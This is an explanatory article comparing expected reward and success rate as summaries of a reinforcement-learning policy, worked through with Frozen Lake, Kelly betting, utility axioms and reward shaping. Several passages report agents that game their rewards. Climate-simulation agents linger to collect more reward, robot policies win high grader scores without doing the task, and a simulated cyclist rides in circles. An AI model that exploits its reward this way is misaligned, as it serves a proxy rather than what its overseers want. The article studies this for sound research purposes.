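# Expected reward and success rate as summaries of a learned policy's performance

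## What expected reward and success rate measure, and when they agree

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Comparing two policies, or deciding whether one is fit for use, requires summarizing many attempts in a few numbers. The two most common are the average score per attempt and the share of attempts that succeed. They usually rank policies the same way, but sometimes the policy with the higher average score succeeds less often.

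The usual measure of performance differs between fields. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, mostly uses the reward an agent collects per attempt. In robotics, according to the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), success rate is the most common metric, though researchers who train robots by reinforcement learning also widely use total reward.

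### A small task and its vocabulary

*Frozen Lake*, a toy task from Gymnasium, a software library of standard test problems, is small enough to work out by hand. The agent starts in the top left corner of a four-by-four grid of ice and has to reach the bottom right corner without falling into any of four holes. At each step it chooses left, down, right or up. The ice is slippery, so by default the agent moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and slides to each side a third of the time. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else, including falling into a hole, earns 0.

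An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. On the lake, an episode ends when the player reaches the goal, falls in a hole, or has taken 100 steps. The return is the total reward collected in one episode, and the expected reward of a policy is its average return over all the episodes it could produce.

An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Cold Takes blog post *Expected Value* gives the example of a scratch-off lottery ticket with an 80% chance of being worthless, a 15% chance of paying $1, a just under 5% chance of paying $10, and a one-in-a-million chance of paying $100,000. The ticket's expected value is about 75 cents, 10 of which come from the $100,000 prize.

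The success rate is the share of episodes that meet a stated yes-or-no criterion. If success for the lottery ticket means winning anything at all, its success rate is 20%, and it would stay at 20% if the top prize shrank to a dollar. On the lake the obvious criterion is reaching the goal. (Gymnasium also has a setting named `success_rate`, which is something else: the chance that a single step goes the way the agent chose.)

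For most tasks, someone has to define success, and the definition can change the measured success rate. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robot learning, counts an episode as a success if the robot meets the task's condition at any moment, so briefly lifting an object is enough. If the robot had to still be holding the object at the end, the same policy could have a lower success rate.

Expected reward and success rate both measure the quality of a policy after training has stopped. A textbook section, *Evaluating RL Algorithms*, distinguishes this from the reward an agent gathers during learning, which matters when the agent learns while in use.

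### Why the two numbers coincide when the reward is 1 or 0

Here is the lake with one sensible policy and that policy's chance of reaching the goal from each square. S is the start, F is frozen ice, H is a hole and G is the goal. The chances are in seventeenths and are for a time limit long enough not to affect them.

```
Board        Chosen direction     Chance of reaching the goal (17ths)
S F F F      ← ↑ ↑ ↑              14  14  14  14
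F H F H      ← H ← H              14   H   9   H
F F F H      ↑ ↓ ← H              14  14  13   H
H F F G      H → ↓ G               H  15  16   G
```

The policy often pushes the player against the edge of the board or away from the goal because the ice is slippery. On every square but one, it chooses a direction from which no slip can end in a hole. The exception is the square between two holes in the second row, where every choice carries a risk. Each number is the plain average of the values of the three squares where the move may end. The goal counts as 17 and a hole as 0, and if the player bumps into the edge and stays put, the square's own value is used. For the square marked 13, the three values are 14, 9 and 16.

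From the start, then, this policy reaches the goal in 14 episodes out of 17, or about 82%. Its expected reward is 14/17 × 1 + 3/17 × 0, which is also 14/17. Nothing about the lake matters to this step. If the return is 1 on success and 0 on failure, and p is the probability of success, then

expected reward = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) states the identity for language models and other policies that generate their answers by sampling. The identity also holds midway through an episode. *RUDDER* (2018), which introduced a method for handling rewards that arrive long after the actions that produced them, notes that with a 0/1 reward the expected return from any state is the probability of success from that state. The right-hand grid therefore shows both quantities. The method in *RUDDER* divides the final reward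 among the moves, and in the 0/1 case each move receives the change it makes in the probability of success. A slip from the square marked 13 up to the square marked 9 would receive −4/17.

Expected reward equals success rate under narrow conditions, which *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out: the reward arrives only at the end, it is either 0 or 1, and there is no discounting (counting later rewards for less). Discounting alone can make the two differ. Patterson and colleagues trained an agent on a maze with a reward of 1 at the exit. By the end of training it reached the exit reliably, but its return hovered between 0.84 and 0.86 because each extra step shrank the reward by 1%.

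Expected reward and success rate are still exactly linked when the reward can take any value between 0 and 1, as when a grader gives partial credit. An episode can be counted as a success if its reward is above a chosen pass mark. Ramasubramanian and colleagues point out that the expected reward equals the area under the curve of success probability as the pass mark runs from 0 to 1. In other words, it is the average of the success rates across all pass marks.

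A success rate computed from a graded score depends on the pass mark, and moving the mark can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy A always scores 0.6, while policy B scores 1 half the time and 0 the other half. With a pass mark of 0.5, A succeeds 100% of the time and B succeeds 50% of the time. With a pass mark of 0.8, A never succeeds and B still succeeds 50% of the time. Averaged over all pass marks between 0 and 1, their success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, which equal their expected rewards. If the reward is always 0 or 1, the choice of pass mark doesn't affect the success rate, because the same episodes pass at every mark between 0 and 1.

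The two measures can also be made to agree. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) randomly labels each episode a success or a failure, with the probability of success equal to the episode's return, so an episode with a return of 0.6 counts as a success with probability 0.6. The overall probability of success then equals the expected return. This is a device for proofs, and it works because the labeling probability preserves the size of the return, which a pass mark discards.

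### What the success rate leaves out

For rewards of any size, sort a policy's episodes into successes and failures and average the returns within each pile. The overall average is then

expected reward = p × (mean return given success) + (1 − p) × (mean return given failure).

The success rate is p and nothing else. The two means are missing from it.

That is harmless as long as the two means are the same for every policy in the comparison. If S is the mean return given success and F is the mean return given failure, the formula rearranges to F + p × (S − F). When S is larger than F, expected reward increases linearly with p, so the two summaries rank the policies identically. This is true of the 0/1 reward, and of a game without draws that pays +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In that game the expected reward is 2p − 1, which can differ in value from the success rate but gives the same ranking.

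The two measures can disagree when S or F varies from one policy to the next. Gymnasium users can cause this on the lake by changing the rewards for the goal, a hole and plain ice. If each step onto ice has a reward of −0.01, a crossing in six moves returns 0.95 and a crossing in sixty returns 0.41, although both are successes.

Robot policies with similar success rates can behave very differently. *RoboEval* (2025), a benchmark for robot manipulation, compared two policies, Pi-0.5 and ACT, on packing a box. Their success rates were 54% and 48%, each with a margin of 14 points either way, so the trials could not show which succeeded more often. But the arm under Pi-0.5 moved with four times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, a measure of rough motion) and travelled 2.7 times as far. On lifting a tray, the jerk differed fivefold, again with overlapping success rates. Four of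 the six policies packed the box in at most 12% of attempts, but they differed in how far through the task they got. Whoever uses the robot decides whether any of this should count. If a reward function penalized rough motion and rewarded partial progress, these differences would affect the expected reward through S and F, but not the success rate.

### Two policies that swap places

The failure term does the most damage when failures are rare and expensive. Take a larger lake where reaching the goal earns 1, falling into a hole costs 30 and running out of time costs 1. Policy A heads briskly for the goal and makes it 95% of the time; in the other 5% of episodes it falls in. Policy B keeps well away from the holes. It reaches the goal only 70% of the time, and when it fails it has simply run out of time. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short.)

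| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 70% |
| Return on success | +1 | +1 |
| Return on failure | −30 | −1 |
| Contribution of successes | 0.95 × 1 = +0.95 | 0.70 × 1 = +0.70 |
| Contribution of failures | 0.05 × (−30) = −1.50 | 0.30 × (−1) = −0.30 |
| Expected reward | −0.55 | +0.40 |

A has a much higher success rate than B but a lower expected reward, and it does worse than never setting out, which would earn 0. Over a thousand episodes, A would gain about 950 from its successes and lose about 1,500 in its fifty falls, while B would net about 400.

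The penalty for a fall would have to drop below 11 to change the ranking by expected reward. A's success rate is 95% whatever the penalty, but its expected reward is 0.95 − 0.05 × (penalty for a fall), which equals B's 0.40 at a penalty of 11 and reaches zero at 19. Below 11, A is the better policy on both summaries. Between 11 and 19, A's expected reward is positive but lower than B's, and above 19 it is negative.

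### Odds and the break-even rule

The figure of 19 is the odds of success when the success rate is 95%. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, which here is 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. A success rate of 70% means odds of 7 to 3.

Now let a success gain G and a failure lose L, and suppose that declining the attempt costs nothing and earns nothing. The attempt has a positive expected reward only if

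p × G > (1 − p) × L.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × G gives the rule in odds:

p / (1 − p) > L / G.

Solving the same inequality for p gives it as a probability:

p > L / (G + L).

For policy A, G is 1 and L is 30, so it needs odds of success better than 30 to 1, which means a success rate above 30/31, or about 96.8%. Its success rate is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, so it falls short. For policy B, G equals L, so it needs only better than even odds, and it meets that requirement with odds of 7 to 3.

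A succeeds in 95% of episodes and would need to succeed in 96.8% to break even. To close that gap, it would have to cut its falls from one episode in 20 to one in 31, a reduction of more than a third. When the success rate is already high, a small increase in it greatly raises the odds of success, which the rule compares with the stakes.

The four-by-four lake gives the same result without invented success rates. The sensible policy from the grid has odds of 14 to 3, so its expected reward is zero when the penalty for a fall is 14/3, or about 4.7, times the reward for reaching the goal. If the penalty is 30, the goal reward is still 1 and running out of time has no penalty, the policy's expected reward is (14 − 90)/17, or about −4.5. A policy that chooses "up" on every step never leaves the top row, which has no holes, because moving up from there hits the edge and slips only go sideways.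 Its success rate is 0% and its expected reward is 0, which is higher than the expected reward of the sensible policy, even though the sensible policy succeeds 82% of the time.

Medicine has long used the same rule. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive it for a doctor who has an estimated probability of disease. The doctor should treat only if that probability times the benefit of treating a sick patient exceeds the probability of health times the harm of treating a healthy one. Doctors can also use the rule in reverse, to infer from a person's threshold how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of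 5%, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. Likewise, someone who would run a policy at a success rate of 95%, but not at 94%, implicitly considers one failure about as bad as 19 successes are good.

Rousson and Zumbrunn also examine a cut-off chosen for accuracy alone. They fitted a model to data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study to predict death from coronary heart disease within 30 years. They then turned it into a yes-or-no test by setting the cut-off at a predicted risk of about 31%, where a standard index of accuracy peaks. The test was useful for a doctor whose own threshold for treatment was near 31%. For thresholds further from 31%, its net benefit (correct treatments minus unnecessary ones, with the unnecessary ones weighted by their relative harm) soon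 fell below what the doctor could get by treating everybody or nobody.

In trading, G and L are the average winning and losing trade. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, report on four AI agents that their own company runs. Two of the agents won almost the same share of their trades, 42.7% and 42.5%, but the first averaged a gain of 0.028% per trade and the second a loss of 0.043%. The first agent's average win was 1.40 times its average loss, so it needed to win 41.7% of its trades to break even, and it did slightly better than that. The second agent's ratio was 1.24, so it needed 44.6% and fell short. Most of the trades were simulated, and both averages are small enough that luck could account for them, so the case is poor evidence about which agent trades better. It does show why a win rate is hard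 to interpret without the break-even rate.

People agree on the calculations for policies A and B but hold three views on what to report. Some favor expected reward, some favor the success rate, and others favor the spread of outcomes, since two policies with the same average can differ in how often they produce a rare extreme. They disagree on four questions: whether every success and every failure counts the same, whether the policy gets one attempt or many, whether the recorded success or reward is the outcome people wanted, and how much a limited number of trials can show.

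## The case for reporting expected reward

People who favor expected reward want a summary that reflects the size of gains and losses, which the success rate leaves out. Their best argument is that anyone with consistent preferences over risky outcomes already ranks those outcomes by an average of some number, so the average is exactly what a decision-maker needs.

Reinforcement learning researchers call a version of this idea the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that any goal a person might have amounts to maximizing the expected sum over time of a single number, the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences the hypothesis covers, starting from a much older theorem from economics.

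### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern is about a person choosing between gambles, where a gamble is any list of outcomes with their probabilities. A policy is a gamble in this sense, because running it produces each possible episode with some probability. The theorem rests on four axioms, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with fruit and chocolate:

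- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Having no view is ruled out.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- Independence: a person who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to a flip of the same coin for a banana or chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
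- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the other two, there is some weighting of the coin at which a flip for an apple or chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four conditions, then every outcome has a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The converse also holds. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof.

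We can construct these numbers for the larger lake from the previous section. We give the best outcome, reaching the goal, a utility of 1 and the worst, falling in, a utility of 0. Running out of time is in between, so by continuity some gamble between the goal and a fall is exactly as good. For a person whose preferences match the rewards of 1 for the goal, −1 for running out of time and −30 for a fall, that gamble has a 29/31 chance of the goal, or about 93.5%, so running out of time has a utility of 29/31.

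By independence, the person can swap every time-out for that gamble without liking the policy any more or less. Every episode then ends at the goal or in a hole. Policy A still reaches the goal 95% of the time. Policy B reaches it 70% of the time directly, and the swapped time-outs add 30% × 29/31, for a total of 98.1%. B is better, as it was by expected reward. Expected utility is therefore a kind of success rate, the chance of the best outcome after exchanging every intermediate outcome for an equally good gamble.

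The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the ranking of gambles. (Multiplying by 31 and subtracting 30 gives back the original rewards.) Utility is otherwise fixed. Squaring the numbers, taking their logarithms or capping them can change which gamble ranks higher. Replacing every return above a pass mark with 1 and every other return with 0 can also change the ranking, unless only two returns were possible.

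Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. It gets its meaning from the preferences that the whole set of rewards represents, and two sets with different numbers can represent the same preferences.

### What a reward at each step requires

The theorem assigns a utility to a whole episode, but a reinforcement learning agent usually receives its reward step by step. Bowling and colleagues show that the four axioms are enough to define a reward for each step if that reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for a step is then the change in utility that the step brings. Most training methods use a simpler Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience.

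A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Without discounting, it works like this. Imagine a fair coin flip between an excellent episode and a dull one, and suppose that one of them must begin with an extra step. The person must not care which one gets the extra step. With discounting, the extra step may shrink the difference in value between the two episodes, but only by a factor γ that depends on the step and not on what follows it. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when utility has the form

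utility of (step, then the rest) = reward for the step + γ × utility of the rest.

Here the reward is fixed only up to scale, so adding a constant to it can change how policies rank. On the lake, an extra 0.01 per step would add up over the episode and favor policies that wander.

Psychologists have shown many times that people's choices violate the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from acting on it. This is a fair answer for an engineer who writes down what a robot should achieve, but less convincing when a program infers the reward from people's choices. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a different objection, that the hypothesis excludes goals a person can't compare or measure on a common scale. Someone who can't say how much mercy a given amount of justice is worth violates the completeness axiom.

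Hard limits, the form many safety requirements take, can also violate independence. Suppose the rule is to maximize reward while falling in at most 5% of episodes. Policy P has an expected reward of 0.5 and falls 4% of the time. Policy Q has an expected reward of 0.8 and falls 6% of the time. P is better under the rule, since Q breaks it. Now suppose a fair coin flip before each episode decides whether to run the original policy or a third one that never falls and has an expected reward of 0.4. The mixture with P falls 2% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.45, while the mixture with Q falls 3% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.6. Both are within the limit, so the mixture with Q is better, a reversal that independence forbids. (The figures are invented, but Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure.) A defender of expected reward can say that this counts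 against the rule, since it treats a slight excess over 5% as intolerable but does not penalize falls below that limit. A regulator who needs a limit that inspectors can check may not be persuaded.

### A correct forecast and a profit

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, reaches a similar position from practice. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he retells a story from his book *Fooled by Randomness*. A manager asks a trader whether the market will go up or down, and the trader confidently answers that it will go up. The manager gets angry when he discovers that the trader is short the market, a position that profits if the market falls. In the book's version, which Jon (2012) quotes in a review for the investing site Dr Wealth, the trader puts the chance of a rise at about 70%.

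Aure's Notes, a site of book summaries, gives figures for such a case: a 70% chance that the market gains 1% and a 30% chance that it loses 10%. The expected change is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × (−10%) = 0.7% − 3% = −2.3%.

If an asset has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, a buyer is right 70% of the time but loses 2.3% on average. Ignoring trading costs, a short seller gains that 2.3% despite being wrong 70% of the time. To break even, the buyer would need the odds of a rise to be 10 to 1, but they are only 7 to 3.

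A policy can also have a high expected reward and a low success rate. Taleb notes that an option can be a good purchase with less than a one in 1,000 chance of paying out, and that venture capital works similarly. He gives a formula for the lognormal, a standard skewed distribution, in which the average stays fixed as the uncertainty grows. When the uncertainty (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is 1, the outcome beats the average 31% of the time. At 4, it does so 2% of the time, and those rare outcomes account for nearly 98% of the expected value. A success rate based on beating the average would therefore fall sharply even though the expected value stayed the same.

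### Thresholds and fat tails

Taleb's main technical point concerns a common shortcut. To estimate what large losses cost, people often choose a threshold K and multiply it by the probability of exceeding it. The true expected loss from outcomes beyond K uses the average size of those outcomes:

true value = P(X > K) × (average of X when X > K)

shortcut = P(X > K) × K.

The ratio of the two is the average outcome beyond the threshold divided by the threshold itself.

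For a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, the ratio tends to 1 as the threshold K rises, because nearly all outcomes above a high threshold are only slightly above it. In Taleb's figures for a bell curve centered on zero, the ratio is about 1.4 at the threshold that one outcome in ten exceeds, and about 1.06 at the threshold that one in 10,000 exceeds. For such rare events, multiplying their number by K gives nearly the same total as adding up their actual sizes.

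Power-law distributions behave differently. The chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α), where α is a number describing how fat the tail is. When α is 1.15, doubling the threshold cuts the chance of exceeding it by only 55%. The average excess over K comes from adding up the chances of going further still:

average excess = ∫ from K to ∞ of (x/K)^(−α) dx = K / (α − 1).

Adding K gives an average outcome of K × α/(α − 1), so the ratio of the average outcome to K is α/(α − 1). At α = 1.15, the ratio is 1.15/0.15, or about 7.7. When 20% of people own 80% of the land, α is about 1.16 and the ratio is a little over 7. The ratio doesn't depend on K, so raising the threshold doesn't help.

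Suppose a robot causes more than $1,000 of damage in 2% of its episodes. Counting each of these accidents as $1,000 gives an average cost of $20 an episode. If the damage follows a power law with α = 1.15, the true average is about $153. Two robots with the same accident rate could differ by that much, and reporting only the accident rate wouldn't show the difference.

Uncertainty about the tail widens the gap. If α is equally likely to be 1.05 or 1.25, the ratio is either 21 or 5. Its average is 13, well above the 7.7 at the midpoint, α = 1.15.

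How far Taleb's argument applies to a learned policy depends on what the policy's reward measures. The argument is strongest where failures cost money or do physical damage. A simulated task with a cap on reward can't have an unlimited power-law tail, though the tail may act like one if the cap is remote. Expected reward is the better quantity to know, but it is harder to estimate than success rate when outcomes are fat-tailed. The share of correct calls settles quickly, while average profit needs far more data, and the true mean isn't finite if α is 1 or less.

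### Ruin under repeated betting

Repeated betting is the standard case against expected value. In each round, a bettor stakes any part of their money, and the stake doubles with 60% probability and is lost otherwise. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so betting everything in every round maximizes expected wealth.

Over ten rounds, this strategy multiplies expected wealth by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. One loss wipes the bettor out, so a bettor has money left only after winning all ten rounds. The chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and those who do it end with 1,024 times their starting money.

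John Kelly found a different rule in 1956. As Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, recount, he showed that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth also maximizes its long-run rate of growth. Suppose the bettor stakes a fraction f each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds about 60% are wins, so the logarithm of wealth grows per round by

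g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

The maximum is where the slope is zero:

0.6 / (1 + f) = 0.4 / (1 − f), which gives f = 0.2.

The Kelly bettor stakes 20%, and g(0.2) is about 0.020, or growth of about 2% a round. Here is the wealth after ten rounds under three strategies, as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Share staked each round | Expected wealth | Wealth after six wins and four losses | Chance of finishing ahead |
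|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 63% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 38% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 0.6% |

Expected wealth and the chance of finishing ahead rank the three in opposite orders.

A Kelly bettor who overestimates the chance of winning could also make the bet in the middle row. For an even-money bet, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so someone who believes the chance is 70% when it is really 60% stakes 40%. That error turns growth of 2% a round into a slow decline. Grady and colleagues give the general formula, in which growth equals the distance of the market's odds from the true probabilities minus the distance of the bettor's beliefs from them, using a standard measure of distance between distributions. Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount to guard against such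 errors.

*KellyBench* tests whether language models can bet well. The agents worked through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, building prediction models and placing bets on each matchday. Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and several models went broke in some runs. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% makes losses unsurprising for an agent with no better information than the market, and Grady and colleagues accept that the data may not have been enough to beat the market. Going broke is harder to excuse, because the rules required a bet every matchday but allowed bets of a penny.

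### Why wealth is not utility

Defenders of expected value reply that the betting example maximizes the wrong quantity. The theorem is about expected utility, and it doesn't require utility to be proportional to money. A person whose utility was proportional to money would be indifferent between 6.19 times their wealth for certain and a 0.6% chance of 1,024 times their wealth. That person should bet everything, and wouldn't regret the policy after going broke. Few people value money this way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, give a similar example: most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $100,000 more on average.

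If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the expected gain in utility from staking a fraction f is g(f), so the bettor stakes 20%. Zero wealth has a utility of minus infinity, so the bettor never stakes everything. Kelly's rule is therefore a case of maximizing expected utility, although it seemed to refute that theory.

Not everyone has to follow it, either. Someone with a debt due tonight may need to double their money in a single round. Betting everything gives them a 60% chance of paying the debt, while betting a fifth of their money gives them no chance.

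I think of this as the crux of the dispute.

The reply works for expected utility, but it implies that average money was the wrong number to report. Someone also has to supply the utilities, and a bank and a household could reasonably supply different ones for the same policy.

### Aims that a step-by-step reward cannot express

Building the right utility into the reward itself would make its average worth reporting, but Skalse and Abate show that this often can't be done with a Markov reward.

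Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each crate it moves, but the value to its owner is the square root of the number of crates moved. One crate is worth 1 to the owner and four crates are worth 2. If every move is the same transition, a Markov reward must be the same for each crate. Without discounting, the total reward for four crates is then four times the reward for one, whatever that reward is, although four crates are worth only twice as much to the owner.

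The same difficulty affects what the agent should do. Skalse and Abate compare a sure reward of 5 with a 50% chance of 11. With square-root utility and nothing earned so far, the sure reward is better, with an expected utility of 2.24 against 1.66. If the agent has already earned 100, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.27 against 10.25. The right choice therefore depends on past earnings, but for any Markov reward there is a best policy that depends only on the current state. If the state doesn't include past earnings, no Markov reward can make the sure reward strictly better in the first case and the gamble strictly better in the second.

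If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable episode in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This theorem means that no Markov reward can express the logarithmic, exponential, power or quadratic utilities that economists use to describe caution. However, the theorem requires the rankings to agree on every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including ones that a particular environment makes impossible. In some environments a suitable reward does exist, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may stop working in another one.

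Bowling and colleagues' remedy is to add the missing history to the state. *KellyBench* does this by including the bankroll in what the agent observes, so the reward can depend on it. After each matchday, the reward is the logarithm of the new bankroll minus the logarithm of the old one. Over the season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial wealth, which is what a Kelly bettor maximizes. Abel and Ho describe later research that extends the idea to goals such as keeping the total reward within a given range.

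Some aims can't be expressed as a Markov reward for other reasons. Skalse and Abate prove that such a reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, which excludes putting safety strictly first and using speed to break ties. They also consider instructions about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start. A reward can capture that instruction in one known environment but not in all environments at once. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two actions in each of two situations, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each. The rewards for the two situations add, so the two acceptable policies together earn the same as the two unacceptable ones, and they can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that check whether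 a suitable reward exists for a given task and construct one if it does.

These results restrict the rewards that can train an agent more than they restrict what a tester can report. A tester with a record of complete episodes can assign a utility to each one and average the utilities, even if no step-by-step reward would produce the same numbers. For anyone who accepts the four axioms, they therefore still support reporting expected utility, but they support reporting expected reward only when the reward scale is also the utility scale.

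An evaluator can ask the person who will rely on the policy whether a certain return of 5 is exactly as good as a coin flip between 0 and 10, and repeat the question across the range of returns that the policy produces. If the person is always indifferent, the average return ranks policies as that person would. If an engineer picked the lake's penalty of 30 only because it made training go well, the average of −0.55 for policy A is little help in deciding whether to use it.

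## The case for reporting the success rate

The previous section defended averaging utility, but most research papers average the reward used to train the agent. Engineers write that reward to make learning work, and they rewrite it when learning stalls. People who favor the success rate argue that this makes the average return a poor measure of performance, because whether a robot put the cup on the shelf doesn't depend on how many points its trainers awarded for it. They also hold that many aims are yes-or-no, so a count of successes leaves out little that matters.

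### When the reward changes and the task does not

In the master's thesis *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, Wolf (2022) trained four standard learning algorithms to steer a simple simulation of the world economy. The simulation tracks excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. Each simulated year, the agent can slow economic growth, make renewables cheaper, do both, or do neither. It succeeds if the economy approaches a state of endless growth on renewable energy, and fails if the economy stagnates on fossil fuels or crosses an upper limit on carbon or a lower limit on output.

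Wolf used three rewards for this task. The original rewarded the agent every year according to its distance from the danger point where the limits meet. The second halved that reward in any year when the agent used one of its two policies, and cut it by three quarters when the agent used both. The third gave 1 for success, −1 for crossing a limit and 0 otherwise.

An average return of 300 is middling under the original reward and impossible under the last one. Returns under the two distance-based rewards are similar in size, but comparing them is no safer. When Wolf added the policy cost, one algorithm's average return fell from about 350 to about 300. An agent that used the same policies as before would also have had a lower return, because the new rule rewarded them less. Wolf therefore compared the agents by their success rate over all training episodes.

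| Reward used in training | DQN | DuelDDQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from danger | 59% | 65% | 12% | 60% |
| Distance, with a cost for policies | 49% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1, −1 or 0 | 43% | 24% | 0% | 2% |

(The column headings are the names of the algorithms. DuelDDQN is an upgraded DQN.)

PPO earned the highest return under the original reward, about 400, and hardly ever succeeded under the other two. The table shows this, but the comparison is rough. Wolf tuned the algorithms for the original reward and didn't retune them for the others. Counting successes during training also penalizes slow learners, which is how Wolf explains why PPO had the highest return but not the highest success rate in the top row. Testing the finished policies would have measured how well each agent performed after training, separately from how fast it learned.

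The original reward had another defect. A successful episode could return anything from 400 to 750, depending partly on how long it lasted. Wolf noticed that trained agents kept slowing the economy even when success was within reach, apparently to collect more reward on the way. Imagine one policy that always succeeds and returns 400, and another that succeeds 60% of the time, returning 750 when it does and 50 when it crosses a limit. The second has the higher average return, at 470. (Both policies are invented, but their returns are within the ranges that Wolf gives.)

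The training reward in *SOLE-R1* is even less suitable as a measure of performance, because it is a vision-language model's estimate of the robot's progress. The model watches video of the robot and gives it a score from −100 to 100. The robot receives no other reward and is never told whether it actually succeeded. The researchers do know, and they use the success rate to compare their model with GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and other graders.

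Returns would have been a poor basis for comparing the graders. Each grader measures progress differently, and some policies got high estimates without doing the task, so the comparison would have favored whichever grader gave the highest scores. Judged by success, robots trained on the study's own model learned 24 of 40 tasks, while robots trained on the rival graders learned fewer than 10.

### Reward shaping

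Researchers have good reason to adjust rewards. A robot that gets 1 for finishing a task and 0 for everything else may never finish by accident, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but these can teach the wrong behavior. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that they rewarded for getting closer to its destination but did not penalize for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near the start.

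Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. Then, for every move from a state s to a state s′, add

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra payment is just the rise in potential. A cyclist who rides in a circle gains nothing, because it pays back on the way out whatever it earned on the way in.

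Over a whole episode, with states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, nearly all of the terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero once the episode is over, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. Ng and his coauthors also proved that any other bonus that depends on the state, the action and the next state will, in some environment, give the highest expected return to a policy that isn't optimal under the original reward.

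Safe shaping still changes the expected return that a paper would report. For example, in the four-by-four frozen lake without discounting, each square's potential could be the sensible policy's chance of reaching the goal from there. That chance is 14/17 at the start, so shaping would lower the sensible policy's expected return from 14/17 to 0, and that of the policy that always chooses "up" from 0 to −14/17. The gap between them would stay the same, but a reader who saw only the 0 could not tell that the sensible policy succeeds 82% of the time.

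Many practical rewards don't have this form. Wolf's original reward was based on the distance from danger each year, not on changes in that distance, which is why lingering increased the total reward. *SOLE-R1* likewise rewards the level of estimated progress at each step. Suppose one robot jumps to a progress of 80 and stays there for 100 steps, while another gains one point per step and finishes the task at 100. The first collects 8,000 and the second 5,050, although only the second succeeds. Rewarding changes in progress would give them 80 and 100. *SOLE-R1* also tested potential-based shaping but found that rewarding the level was enough, so the problem doesn't always arise.

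These problems come from reporting the training reward. A tester could avoid them and still report expected reward by scoring every policy with one fixed evaluation reward. But someone would have to set a value for every possible outcome and persuade other researchers to use the same values. Agreeing on what counts as finishing the task is usually easier.

### What discounting does to a ranking

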